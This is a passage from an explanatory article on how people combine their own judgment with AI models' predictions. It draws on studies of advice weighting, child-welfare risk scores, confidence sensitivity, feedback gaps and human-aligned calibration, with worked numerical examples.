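The best constant weight for the planner's forecast is two thirds. The combined forecast is then more accurate than either the planner's or the model's, so it would pass a test for complementarity alone. But the planner could have eliminated the error by starting from the model's forecast and adding the promotion's effect. A constant weight applies equally to the planner's useful knowledge of promotions and their poor judgment of routine demand.

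Balakrishnan and colleagues tested their hypothesis in an online experiment in which people predicted demand for 20 products and could see an algorithm's predictions. Participants did tend to give the algorithm's predictions a constant weight relative to their own judgment, and this increased their prediction error by 20% to 61%.

The researchers then tested two remedies in further experiments. Telling people which features the algorithm used, but not how it used them, helped them decide when and how far to depart from its predictions and reduced their prediction error by 25%. The second remedy, designed to get people to stop averaging and adjust the algorithm's prediction only for their private information, reduced error by 34%.

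The first remedy takes little effort, since most developers can list a model's inputs even if they can't explain its workings. It is likely to work best when people can compare the list with specific facts they know. A planner who sees that promotions are not on the list can tell that the estimate needs adjusting, while a radiologist who reads "chest X-ray" on the list has much less information to guide an adjustment.

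The second remedy is for the software to ask people what they know that is not on the list and how much difference it makes, rather than asking for a new forecast. In the bedside example, adjusting a score of 0.30 for the sign gives 0.75. A weighted average of the score and the doctor's own estimate from the sign alone, 0.57, could never be higher than 0.57, even though the combined evidence is stronger than either part.

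People also have to estimate how much their information matters. If the planner thinks a promotion adds 80 units instead of 40, the adjusted forecasts for promoted products are 40 units too high, and the average squared error is 800, the same as for the model alone. A designer can reduce this risk by showing how much similar promotions have changed sales.

### Child-welfare screeners and incorrect risk scores

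Evidence from a county government is more encouraging than experiments like these, which make people look rather poor at using models. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When someone reports possible abuse or neglect, a call worker decides whether to "screen in" the case, which starts an investigation, or screen it out.

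The workers have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since August 2016. It uses county records to estimate, for each child in a case, the risk that the authorities will remove the child from home and the risk that the hotline will receive another report about the child. It turns these estimates into scores from 1 to 20 and shows the worker the highest one. If a child's score for removal is 18 or more, the worker needs a supervisor's approval to screen out the case.

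The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so the tool had calculated some scores from incorrect data. Most of the displayed scores were still equal or close to the correct ones, but some were wrong enough to change whether the approval rule applied. The researchers could recalculate the scores and compare them with those on the screen, which gave them a rare chance to see how experienced workers respond to wrong estimates in real decisions.

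The workers' decisions changed noticeably after the county introduced the tool, so they were using it. But they were less likely to follow its recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. The tool did not significantly change racial and socioeconomic disparities at the level the researchers examined.

The workers could catch errors because they had heard the call and could look up the family's history themselves. According to *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020), the correct child-welfare history was still visible in the county's data systems when the tool miscalculated the inputs based on it, and workers also screened in low-scoring cases because of their experience and outside information. The fault in effect made the correct records private information, since the workers could see them but the score did not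 reflect them.

The workers may have departed more often from incorrect scores than from correct ones without recognizing which scores were wrong. A worker who always gave the score the same weight relative to their own judgment would show the same pattern, because their judgment would disagree with incorrect scores more often. The result is therefore compatible with naive advice weighting and does not show that people know when to trust a model.

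Departing from a score also doesn't necessarily lead to a better decision. The researchers judged the displayed scores against recalculated ones, which are only estimates of risk. De-Arteaga and colleagues stress that workers are not supposed to follow the score every time, because a decision to investigate also depends on resources, recent investigations and what the caller said. A worker may trust the score as an estimate of risk and still have a good reason to decide differently.

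Even so, the case gives designers a reason to make the underlying records easily accessible to the person who decides. If the county had shown workers only the score, or had automated the decision, a fault in the database would have directly affected which children were investigated. The case also gives designers a reason to let workers override the score. The county required a supervisor's approval for overrides, but workers still overrode wrong scores.

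People may be better at catching errors in one direction than in the other. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a study of Maryland judges who received sentencing recommendations that contained calculation errors. The judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too high, but for violent offenses they were more likely to go along with those that were mistakenly too low. A designer who relies on people to catch a model's errors should therefore check separately how often they correct overestimates and underestimates.

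## Helping the person judge how reliable the model is

Unlike the ideal users in the earlier examples, real users often don't know how often each score goes with disease, or how precise the model's forecasts are. A hospital may have just bought the model, its developer may have recently updated it, or a scientist may want predictions about experiments nobody has run. Without some idea of how closely a model's outputs match the truth, people can't work out how much weight to give them, even if they never count the same evidence twice.

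Designers can give people some of the knowledge they need to judge a model's reliability through track records, feedback on outcomes, better confidence values, and estimates of whether the person or the model is more likely to be right about a given case. How much help a person needs depends on how much anyone must know about the model to use it safely.

### When a model of unknown quality is safe to use

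Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, consider a person who wants a guarantee that their decisions will be no worse on average with the model than without it, whatever the model's quality turns out to be.

In Byun and Wilder's framework, the truth is a normally distributed quantity, such as the effect of a new teaching method. The person has one signal about it and the model supplies another. Each signal is a multiple of the truth plus an error. Byun and Wilder scale the person's signal so that it is the best prediction the person could make alone, and they measure loss by squared error.

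The person knows how much each signal varies and how closely the two move together, because they can easily get hundreds of predictions from the model and compare them with their own. They don't know the covariance between the model's signal and the truth, because estimating it requires real outcomes. The *uncertainty set* contains every value of this covariance that the person considers possible. A rule for combining the signals is safe if its expected loss is no higher than the person's own for every value in the set and lower for at least one.

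A person who knew the covariance could benefit from almost any model that adds information, even one whose predictions they should adjust away from. Without knowing the covariance, they may not be able to tell which way to adjust.

Byun and Wilder prove that two beliefs are enough to make the model safe to use. The person must believe that the model's covariance with the truth is above some positive minimum, δ, and that the model's errors are either uncorrelated or negatively correlated with their own. The model is useful if its output tends to be high when the person's prediction is too low. Covariance with the truth makes this more likely, but shared errors make it less likely, because a model that shares the person's errors tends to be too high when their prediction is too high, and so seems to confirm it. Uncorrelated or negatively correlated errors don't offset the covariance with the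 truth, so giving the model a small positive weight always reduces the expected loss.

Positively correlated errors don't rule the model out. If γ is the largest shared-error covariance the person considers possible, a safe positive weight exists exactly when

γ < δ × (error variance in the person's signal ÷ total variance of the person's signal).

The guaranteed fall in squared error is the square of the gap between the two sides, divided by the variance of the model's signal.

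Suppose the truth has a variance of 1 and the person's signal has a variance of 0.5. Because of the scaling, the signal's covariance with the truth is also 0.5, so its error variance is 0.5 − 0.5² = 0.25, half of the signal's variance. The person's expected squared error is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If the model's covariance with the truth is at least 0.4, the shared-error covariance must be below 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The table assumes the model's signal has a variance of 1.

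| Largest shared-error covariance | Best safe weight on the model | Guaranteed squared error |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.3 | 0.41 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.46 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.49 |
| 0.2 or more | none | 0.50 |

At a shared-error covariance of 0.3, the two signals have a covariance of 0.5 with each other. If the model's covariance with the truth is 0.4, adding a tenth of its signal to the person's prediction raises the squared error to 0.53. If the model's covariance with the truth is 0.6, the same adjustment lowers the error to 0.49. A person who can't rule out either value can't use the model without risking a larger error.

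The model's and the person's predictions covary partly because both follow the truth and partly because they share errors. Separating these parts simplifies the condition. The model is safe to use if its prediction covaries more with the truth than with the person's prediction. In the example, the covariance between the two predictions must be below 0.4. A designer can measure this covariance before any outcomes are known, then judge whether the model's covariance with the truth is plausibly higher.

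The limit on the shared-error covariance is lower for better experts. If the person's signal had a variance of 0.8, only a fifth of that variance would be error, and the limit would fall from 0.2 to 0.08.

Byun and Wilder extend the argument to yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to fund an experiment. Their rule overrides the person only when the evidence favors doing so at every model quality in the uncertainty set. This test is strict, and a person willing to risk a small loss if the model is poor for a larger gain if it is good could reasonably use many models that fail it.

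### Shared errors in real forecasts

Byun and Wilder then checked whether language models make different errors from people. They compared GPT-5's forecasts with 7,383 human forecasts on 181 questions from ForecastBench, a collection of questions based on prediction markets and regularly published data. They also compared predictions by people and by the smaller GPT-5-mini of the results of 43 social science survey experiments.

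Human and model errors were positively correlated in both cases, so the researchers tried prompts that might make the model's errors differ from people's. The table gives the correlation under some of these prompts.

| Prompt | ForecastBench | Survey experiments |
|---|---|---|
| No special instruction | 0.963 | 0.216 |
| Predict the human error and correct for it | 0.995 | 0.175 |
| Go against typical forecasters | 0.498 | −0.338 |
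| Reason differently from the model's own first answer | 0.966 | 0.213 |
| Reason differently from a human forecaster | 0.985 | not tested |
| Ignore the background information | 0.967 | not tested |

The correlation was negative in only one of the 12 combinations of prompt and data set, when GPT-5-mini was prompted to go against typical forecasters on the survey experiments. That prompt raised the model's mean squared error from 0.0285 to 0.0351, but it also made the model more useful to people. Combining its predictions with the human ones reduced the human error from 0.00524 to 0.00490, about 6%, compared with about 3% under the ordinary prompt. On ForecastBench, combining the predictions reduced the human error by at most 0.001 under any prompt, from 0.154 to 0.153.

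The ForecastBench results need some caution. The figure of 0.154 is for human forecasts that the researchers had rescaled to fit the outcomes. The original human forecasts had a mean squared error of 0.514, and GPT-5's had 0.451. Both are worse than answering 50% to every question, which would score 0.25 or better. Forecasts of yes-or-no events also share errors for a reason unrelated to how people or models think. If two forecasters each give 60% to an event that happens, both are 40 points too low, however different their evidence was. The correlation of 0.963 therefore probably exaggerates how alike the forecasters are.

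Asking a model to think differently seems to be an unreliable way to get complementary information from it. Byun and Wilder conclude that developers may have to train models to provide it.

### Track records by type of case

A record of a model's past performance can help people judge its reliability, but a single overall figure is not enough, because a model can be good at some types of case and poor at others. The best way to combine its predictions with a person's can also vary between topics. Byun and Wilder calculated the best weights for human and model predictions on all topics but one, then used them on the topic they had left out. For survey experiments on attitudes to immigration, the squared error was about six times as high as with weights fitted to that topic. For experiments on agenda setting, the error was almost the same with either set of weights. None of their measures reliably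 predicted where weights from other topics would perform poorly.

A model's track record should come from cases like the one at hand, but narrow categories contain few cases. If a model was right in 80% of 50 similar cases, the margin of error is about ±11 percentage points. With 400 cases, it is about ±4. The display should show the number of cases as well as the percentage.

The system should also show how often the model is right when the person is wrong. Suppose a doctor and two models each get 80 of the same 100 yes-or-no cases right. Of the 20 cases the doctor gets wrong, one model gets 5 right and the other gets 15. Although the models are equally accurate overall, someone who could always tell whether to believe the doctor or the model would be right in 85 cases with the first model and 95 with the second.

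People without such a record generalize from the few answers they have seen. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 18,972 examples of this. Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks, including law, arithmetic and moral reasoning.

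For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing a model's answer to one didn't change people's estimates of whether it would get the other right. When people did change their estimates, they often relied on ideas about which abilities go together, and these ideas can be wrong for language models. For example, people who saw Llama-2 70B correctly calculate an economic quantity became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, but it got the arithmetic question wrong. People were also more likely to change their estimates after seeing a wrong answer than after seeing a right one.

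A model that knows more can serve its users worse if they trust it on questions it gets wrong. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user may correctly limit the first to arithmetic, where it is always right. The same user may see the second solve a hard calculus problem and trust it with all three subjects. If the questions are divided evenly among the subjects, the second model is right only two thirds of the time.

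The researchers looked for this effect in eight real models by scoring how well people's expectations matched each model's answers, with extra weight on wrong answers that people expected to be right. For users who would rely on a model if they thought it more than 50% likely to be right, GPT-4 had the best score (0.569) and the small Alpaca 7B the worst (0.466). For users who required 99%, Alpaca scored better than GPT-4 (0.392 versus 0.379).

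The second difference is small, and the expectations came from a statistical model of the survey answers, not from people who had used these systems. The systems are also old, and current ones may make surprising errors on different tasks. Vafa and colleagues did not test a remedy. Their results suggest that a track record should highlight tasks that look easy but that the model often gets wrong, since people are unlikely to expect failures there.

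### Confidence that separates right answers from wrong ones

Track records describe groups of cases, so to judge a single answer, people often look at the model's confidence in it. Calibration makes confidence values correct on average, but doesn't ensure that they help.

Suppose a person is right 60% of the time, whatever the model's confidence, and a calibrated model is right 70% of the time. If the model reports 70% confidence in every answer, the person's best option is to always follow it, which makes them right 70% of the time. Another calibrated model is equally accurate but reports 95% confidence in half its answers and 45% in the rest. The person can follow this model when it reports 95% and otherwise rely on their own judgment, which makes them right 77.5% of the time.

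Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, define *metacognitive sensitivity* as how well a model's confidence distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones. They measure it as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means confidence separates the two no better than chance, and 1 means it separates them perfectly. A designer can often fix poor calibration after training by rescaling the confidence values, but improving sensitivity usually means changing the model or its training.

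Their theory assumes that a person is right with probability h and knows it. As the model's confidence rises, so does the chance that its answer is right, and at some *switch point* this chance equals h. The person should follow the model above that point and their own judgment below it. If m is the model's accuracy, and its confidence values for right and wrong answers follow bell curves on a log-odds scale whose averages are d standard deviations apart, the person's final accuracy is

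h × [m × Φ(r) + (1 − m) × Φ(r + d)] + m × [1 − Φ(r)],

where r = (logit h − logit m)/d − d/2. Here logit means the logarithm of the odds, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value. Φ(r) is the share of the model's right answers that fall below the switch point, and Φ(r + d) is the share of its wrong answers that do.

For example, suppose the person and the model are each right 55% of the time and the model's sensitivity is 0.99, which makes d about 3.29. Then r is −1.645, and 5% of the model's right answers and 95% of its wrong ones fall below the switch point. The person therefore relies on their own judgment in 0.55 × 0.05 + 0.45 × 0.95 = 45.5% of cases and is right in 55% of these, or about 25% of all cases. The model's right answers above the switch point add another 52.3% of all cases. Together, the person and the model are right about 77% of the time, compared with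 55% for either alone.

Li and Steyvers tested this with 110 people, who watched a three-second animation of colored dots and chose the most common of four colors. They then saw an AI assistant's answer and confidence and could change their own answers. Each person worked with one of five assistants for 100 trials. The last column of the table shows the formula's result for a person who is right 55% of the time, the average before advice.

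| Assistant's accuracy | Assistant's sensitivity | People's accuracy before advice | People's accuracy after advice | Accuracy under the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| 0.66 | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

Higher sensitivity helped people a good deal when the assistant's accuracy stayed the same. The least accurate assistant also helped people significantly more than three of the more accurate ones. A designer who chose between these assistants by accuracy alone could easily pick one that helps people less.

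Sensitivity doesn't matter for someone who is only guessing, because that person should always follow the model. The experiment also had favorable conditions. People saw the right answer after every trial, so they could learn what each confidence value meant, and two assistants had a sensitivity of 0.99, which few real models reach. No participant had information that the model lacked. In practice, a person may know most about the cases in which the model is confidently wrong, as with the broken leg.

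Designers can measure sensitivity from the same records they use to measure accuracy. Both are worth measuring because one doesn't fully predict the other. Li and Steyvers found a correlation of 0.84 between them across variants of open language models on a reading test.

### Confidence that people read into the wording

Chatbots usually give an answer in prose without a confidence value. People then have to judge from the wording how likely the answer is to be right, and they aren't good at it.

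In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues studied the language models GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o. They calculated each model's internal confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. They then showed 122 people the models' answers and usual explanations, and asked them how likely each answer was to be right.

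The models' internal confidence separated right from wrong answers fairly well, with a sensitivity between 0.75 and 0.78. People's estimates had a sensitivity of about 0.59 to 0.60, not much better than chance. People were also too confident in the models on the multiple-choice questions. The explanations conveyed little of the models' internal information about which answers were doubtful.

In a second experiment with 179 people, the researchers varied the wording and length of the explanations. Some began with a phrase such as "I am not sure", others with "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". The length ranged from a bare statement of about nine words to a long explanation of typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model. People responded sensibly to the phrases, but they also trusted longer explanations more, even though the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong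 ones. Their sensitivity was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements.

The remedy is to match the wording to the model's internal confidence, with "I am not sure" below one threshold, "I am sure" above another, and "I am somewhat sure" in between. Steyvers and colleagues estimated its effect by selecting, from the second experiment, only the judgments for which the phrase happened to match the model's confidence. In those cases, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right from wrong answers for all three models, although they were still generally worse than the models' internal confidence. This was a simulation from existing data, so it doesn't show how people would respond to a chatbot that always worked this way.

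Most participants also knew little about the subjects. On the multiple-choice questions, they accepted the model's answer 82% of the time, and when they chose a different answer, they were right less often than the model. Experts might be less impressed by long explanations.

Designers can easily apply these results by keeping explanations short and stating the uncertainty at the start. A longer explanation is worthwhile when it contains something the person can check, such as findings from a report they may have overlooked.

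### Feedback, and outcomes that nobody sees

People could learn how reliable a model is by seeing the outcomes of decisions they make with it. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) cites a survey of 124 studies of people making decisions with AI, and participants were told the outcomes in only six. When people use models poorly in experiments, it may therefore be partly because they had no way to improve.

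Without feedback, people seem to rely on rough rules. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) describes an experiment in which people received verbal advice from an opaque algorithm. They may have stayed close to their first estimates, adjusted them more or less depending on their confidence, and treated advice that agreed with them differently from advice that did not. Participants as a whole showed no sign of learning over time. The experiment does not show whether telling people the outcomes would have changed this.

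Feedback works best when it is accurate and prompt, and when people can see the features that predict the outcome. A designer can link each outcome to the model's prediction and to what the person thought at the time, so that a doctor who learns months later that a patient had cancer doesn't have to remember what the model predicted. But in many jobs, people learn the outcomes of only some decisions.

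de Véricourt and Gurkan (2022), in *Is your machine better than you?*, analyze this problem mathematically. A decision-maker, such as a doctor who decides whether to order biopsies, repeatedly gets a machine's recommendation and may overrule it. The doctor finds out whether the machine was right only after ordering the biopsy. The doctor's beliefs about the machine therefore affect which evidence the doctor sees, and this evidence in turn affects the beliefs.

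Under some conditions, the doctor never works out whether the machine is better and keeps overruling it regularly, without ever ignoring it completely. The doctor may also wrongly conclude that it is better. More experience doesn't necessarily solve either problem. The doctor in this analysis concentrates on making the best decision for each patient and so never orders a biopsy just to test the machine.

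In the bedside example, seeing outcomes for only some patients can mislead even a doctor who decides well. Suppose that treatment reveals whether a patient was sick, and that nobody follows up untreated patients. The doctor follows the best policy, treating only patients with both a score of 0.30 and the sign. Three quarters of them turn out to be sick, so the doctor could easily conclude that the model's scores are far too low, although the model is perfectly calibrated.

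If the doctor therefore starts treating everyone with that score, the loss rises from 0.47 to 1.46 per patient. The doctor would eventually correct this mistake after seeing the outcomes for all 500 patients, only 30% of whom were sick. A mistaken belief that certain patients are healthy can last much longer, because a doctor who doesn't treat them gets no evidence against it.

The best remedy is to find out what happened to some of the cases nobody acted on. A hospital could follow up a random sample of untreated patients, or search its records for those who came back, as researchers could with the emergency-room patients. Where this is impossible, designers should label the track record with the cases it covers. A figure such as "75% of treated patients with this score were sick" is accurate, but a doctor who overlooks the word "treated" will misread it.

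### Estimating who is more likely to be right

People choosing between their own answer and the model's have to judge their own reliability too. A model's low confidence is a poor reason to reject its answer if the person is even less likely to be right.

*Who Should I Trust* (Ma, Lei and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that estimates both. Participants saw five facts about a person, such as age, education and occupation, and predicted whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. The system had to estimate each participant's accuracy on each case because, in a small preliminary study, people's confidence was unrelated to how often they were right.

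1. The participant makes 20 predictions without help.
2. The system fits a decision tree to these predictions and turns it into if–then rules.
3. The participant corrects any rules that do not match how they decide.
4. For each new case, the system finds the ten most similar past cases with known answers, applies the participant's rules to them and checks how often the rules are right.

The system gives less weight to past cases that are less similar to the new one. A past case at distance x from the new one gets a weight of w = 2/(2 + x). It contributes w + (1 − w)/2 if the rules get it right and (1 − w)/2 if they get it wrong. The system averages these contributions to estimate how likely the rules are to be right about the new case. If the rules are right in eight of ten past cases that are all at distance 2, each weight is 0.5 and the estimate is (8 × 0.75 + 2 × 0.25)/10 = 0.65. The system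 reports 65% rather than 80% because the past cases are not very similar to the new one.

In a test with 30 people, when either the person or the model was right, but not both, the system correctly identified which one 76.4% of the time. A simple rule of trusting the model whenever its confidence is above 0.7 did so 66.7% of the time.

Ma and colleagues then ran an experiment with 289 valid participants to compare three ways of using the estimates. The model was right 70% of the time.

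| Design | What the person sees | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | The case only | 72.1% |
| Model confidence | The model's answer and its confidence | 72.0% |
| Direct display | The model's answer and both estimates | 75.8% |
| Adaptive workflow | The model's answer at once if the model is more likely to be right; otherwise only after the person has answered | 76.7% |
| Adaptive recommendation | The model's answer only if the model is more likely to be right; otherwise just an explanation | 75.4% |

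All three designs did better than the person or the model alone, but only the adaptive workflow was significantly better than showing the model's confidence (p = 0.027; for the other two, p = 0.078). The improvement came mainly from cases in which the model was wrong, because people were less likely to follow it. But when the model was right with low confidence, people with the adaptive recommendation, which could hide the model's answer, did worse than those who always saw its answer and confidence.

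Showing the model's confidence didn't help here, although it helped a lot in Li and Steyvers' experiment. One reason is probably that the confidence contained little information about whether the model was right. The model was right in eight of the ten cases with high confidence and six of the ten with low confidence, a sensitivity of only about 0.62. Still, someone who was right 72% of the time in both sets of cases could have reached 76% by following the model only when its confidence was high. People who saw the confidence alone gained nothing, while those with the other designs came close to 76%. When a model's confidence is only weakly related to its accuracy, it may help to tell people when to rely on themselves.

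Among participants who saw the estimates directly, about a third said they followed whichever was higher, a quarter ignored them, and nearly a quarter doubted that a system could measure their ability. Some also lost confidence when they saw a low estimate for themselves. The adaptive workflow avoids some of these problems because it never shows the person a score, and about half of its users said that answering first made them think harder. But users found it more complex than a system that showed only the model's confidence.

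An important weakness of the method is that it estimates people's accuracy from recorded facts and explicit rules, so it can't allow for something they have just noticed about the case. Someone who had seen Professor Glotz's broken leg might still get the message that the model was more likely to be right about his Friday evening. Participants in the income experiment had no such private information. When people do have it, the display should label its estimate as based on the recorded data and prompt them to add what else they know before it recommends whom to trust.

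## Collecting the person's information and combining it with the model's

A designer can have the software combine a person's knowledge with the model's estimate, rather than leaving the person to weigh one against the other. The person reports what they know, the software uses past cases to calculate how much that report should change the estimate, and the person decides after seeing the combined estimate. The software must ask a question that people can answer well, and it needs enough records to learn how their answers relate to outcomes.

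### What to ask for

The simplest approach is to ask for the person's judgment before they see the model's output, so that it rests only on their own evidence. If the doctor estimates the risk after seeing a score of 0.30, the estimate mixes the bedside sign with the score, and the two are hard to separate afterwards. The software can also ask how confident the person is, even if only as low, medium or high.

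A third option is to ask people only for what the model lacks. In *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, Ibrahim, Kim and Tong propose asking people how much the algorithm should adjust its forecast to account for information it has not used, rather than asking for a full forecast. They call the answer the *private information adjustment*.

In the store example, promotions add 40 units for half the products, the model predicts routine demand exactly, and the planner misjudges it by 20 units in either direction. Suppose the planner gives a full forecast and the software subtracts the model's. A gap of 60 units can only mean a promotion, and a gap of −20 can only mean no promotion. But a gap of 20 could be a promotion with routine demand judged too low, or no promotion with routine demand judged too high. Half the products have this gap, and the software's best option is to add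 20 units for each, which is always wrong by 20. The average squared error across all products is 200. If the planner instead gives only the amount to add for promotions, the error is zero.

*Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* uses simplified mathematical models to prove that asking for the adjustment works better because human judgment contains random error. If the planner judged routine demand without error, the software could recover the promotion's effect exactly from the full forecast, and asking for either would work equally well.

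The software can also correct the adjustments. If a planner regularly reports 80 units for promotions that add 40, the software can detect this from past sales and halve the figure.

How the software uses people's answers also affects accuracy. *Demand Planning for the Digital Supply Chain* (Brau, Aloysius and Siemsen, 2023) presents a method that uses human judgment in training the forecasting model, by repeatedly weighting people's judgments and the model's predictions. The method was more accurate than four established methods, including letting people adjust the finished forecast, averaging the two forecasts, and giving the model people's judgments as an ordinary input.

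### Why calibrated confidence can mislead a sensible doctor

When people combine their own confidence with a model's, most are more willing to act the higher either one is. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, call a decision rule with this property *monotone*. If a doctor following such a rule treats one patient, they will also treat any other patient for whom both the doctor's confidence and the model's are at least as high.

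They prove that in some cases every monotone rule is worse than the best possible rule, even though the model is perfectly calibrated and the person's confidence rises with the true risk. This can happen even if the model has learned the exact probability of the outcome given its inputs.

Suppose a shadow on some patients' X-rays raises the model's score from 0.20 to 0.30 and also makes the doctor suspicious. When there is no shadow, any suspicion the doctor has comes from something the model can't see.

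| Score | Doctor | Patients | Sick | Probability of disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | not suspicious | 400 | 40 | 0.10 |
| 0.20 | suspicious | 100 | 60 | 0.60 |
| 0.30 | not suspicious | 200 | 60 | 0.30 |
| 0.30 | suspicious | 300 | 90 | 0.30 |

The model is calibrated, since 100 of the 500 patients with the lower score are sick and 150 of the 500 with the higher score are. The doctor's suspicion is also informative, because 37.5% of the suspected patients are sick, compared with 17% of the others. With the usual losses of 6 and 4 and a threshold of 0.4, the doctor should treat only the suspected patients with the *lower* score, which gives an average loss of 1.30 per patient.

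No monotone rule can do this. A doctor who treats suspicious cases at 0.20 must also treat them at 0.30, and the loss rises to 1.60. The best monotone rule is to treat nobody, which gives a loss of 1.50 and makes no use of what the doctor knows. A doctor could learn the better rule from enough feedback, but it would seem perverse to act on a suspicion only when the model's score is low.

### Calibrating the model to the person's judgment

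The problem in this example is that a higher score sometimes goes with a lower risk once the doctor's suspicion is known. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez say that a model's confidence is *aligned* with the person's if this never happens, meaning that whenever both confidence levels are at least as high in one case as in another, the outcome is at least as likely. With perfect alignment, some monotone rule is at least as good as any other rule based on the two confidence levels.

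Small violations do limited harm. Suppose violations exceed α in at most a fraction α of cases. With losses of 6 and 4, the average loss per patient under the best monotone rule is then at most 12α higher than under the best rule of any kind, or at most 0.12 higher when α is 0.01.

A designer can achieve alignment through *multicalibration*, which means that a model is calibrated within each of several groups of cases as well as overall. Each group here contains the cases in which the person reported the same confidence. For example, when the model gives 0.60 and the doctor is suspicious, 60% of the patients must be sick. The model's value must match the share of sick patients in every other combination too. *Human-aligned calibration* means that confidence values are both calibrated and aligned.

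Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez describe a simple way to get there:

1. For each past case, record the person's confidence before they saw the model, the model's score and the outcome.
2. Sort the cases by the person's confidence level.
3. Within each level, divide the cases into equal-sized groups by the model's score.
4. Replace the score with the share of cases in that group that had the outcome.

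For a new patient, the doctor first reports a confidence level, and the software then looks up the matching group. In the X-ray example, a suspicious doctor would see 0.60 instead of 0.20 and would correctly treat the patient. In the original bedside example, the software would replace 0.30 with 0.75 when the sign was present and with 0.125 when it was absent.

The display has to make clear that the new number already includes the doctor's judgment, or the doctor may count the same suspicion twice.

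### Does alignment help real people?

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez first looked for misalignment in the data on art, sarcasm, cities and census records that Guo and colleagues also analyzed. They used 15,063 predictions by 471 people in the United States. On all four tasks, people raised their confidence more when the model's confidence was higher, as the theory assumes. People with the model did better than the model alone only on cities, where alignment was nearly perfect. On art, for example, people ranked a positive case above a negative one 73% of the time alone and 82% of the time with the model, while the model alone did so 87% of the time.

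The four tasks differ in many other ways, so this is weak evidence for alignment. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez therefore ran an experiment with 703 people that controlled alignment directly (*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, 2025).

Participants played a card game. In each of 24 rounds, they saw 21 of the 65 red and black cards in a pile and guessed the color of a card drawn at random from it. They gave their confidence, saw an AI model's confidence, and could then change their guess. The model's confidence was perfectly calibrated by design. The experimenters varied alignment by biasing which cards people saw. In the least aligned group, people saw too few red cards when the pile had more red cards than the model's confidence suggested, and too many when the pile had fewer.

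Two other groups, one with an unbiased selection of cards and one with the opposite bias, had much better alignment. The largest violation of alignment was 0.06 and 0.10 in these groups, compared with 0.20 in the least aligned group. When people's first guess was not the best one, they switched to the best one at least 15 percentage points more often in the well-aligned groups.

Multicalibration helped much less. The researchers used data from 302 additional players to correct the model's confidence for a fourth group, which saw cards biased in the same misleading way as the least aligned group's cards. This reduced the largest violation from 0.20 to 0.12 but raised the share of best final guesses by only about 2 percentage points. The evidence for that gain was strong only when people's first guess was already the best one. The researchers expect more calibration data or finer groups to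 give larger gains.

The experiment provides stronger evidence that alignment matters than that a designer can create it afterwards. The large differences came from changing what people saw, which a hospital usually can't do.

### Why no fixed formula is safe

Designers who want to avoid collecting all these records cannot safely rely on a formula that combines the person's probability with the model's, such as averaging the two or following whichever is further from 0.5. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves this for the case where the person and the model are both calibrated.

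Peng and colleagues consider yes-or-no predictions that count as either right or wrong. A formula takes each party's calibrated probability and returns a yes or a no. It is *reliable* if it is at least as accurate as the less accurate party in every possible situation, which is a low standard. They prove that the only reliable formulas always follow the same party, unless another party is completely certain.

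The table shows why, using two hospitals where the doctor and the model give exactly the same probabilities equally often.

| Doctor's probability | Model's probability | Patients | Sick at hospital 1 | Sick at hospital 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 90 | 90 | 80 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 40 | 20 | 10 |

The doctor and the model are calibrated at both hospitals, and each diagnoses 80% of patients correctly. When they disagree, averaging their probabilities and following whichever is more confident both result in diagnosing disease. That diagnosis is always correct at hospital 2, where accuracy rises to 87%, and always wrong at hospital 1, where accuracy falls to 73%, below either alone. Diagnosing disease only when both probabilities are 0.9 reverses the results, with 87% accuracy at hospital 1 and 73% at hospital 2.

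The probabilities alone are not enough to determine which hospital one is in. Calibration measures how often a 0.9 from the doctor is right overall, but not how often it is right when the model gives 0.4.

The exception for certainty applies to Professor Glotz's broken leg. If a calibrated person gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1, no other evidence can change it, so following that person's judgment is always safe. An organization could therefore let the model decide and have the person override only obvious errors, or let the person decide and have the model override only obvious errors. A probability of 0.95 isn't enough, because the model's prediction might show that this case belongs to the other 5%.

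The theorem is about the worst case, so it does not mean that averaging usually fails. Peng and colleagues note that combining predictions is known to work under either of two conditions. The first is that the predictions are independent, which is hard to ensure when a doctor and a model look at the same patient. The second is that someone has learned from past cases how the predictions and outcomes are related, which is the approach multicalibration takes.

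### Exchanging estimates until they agree

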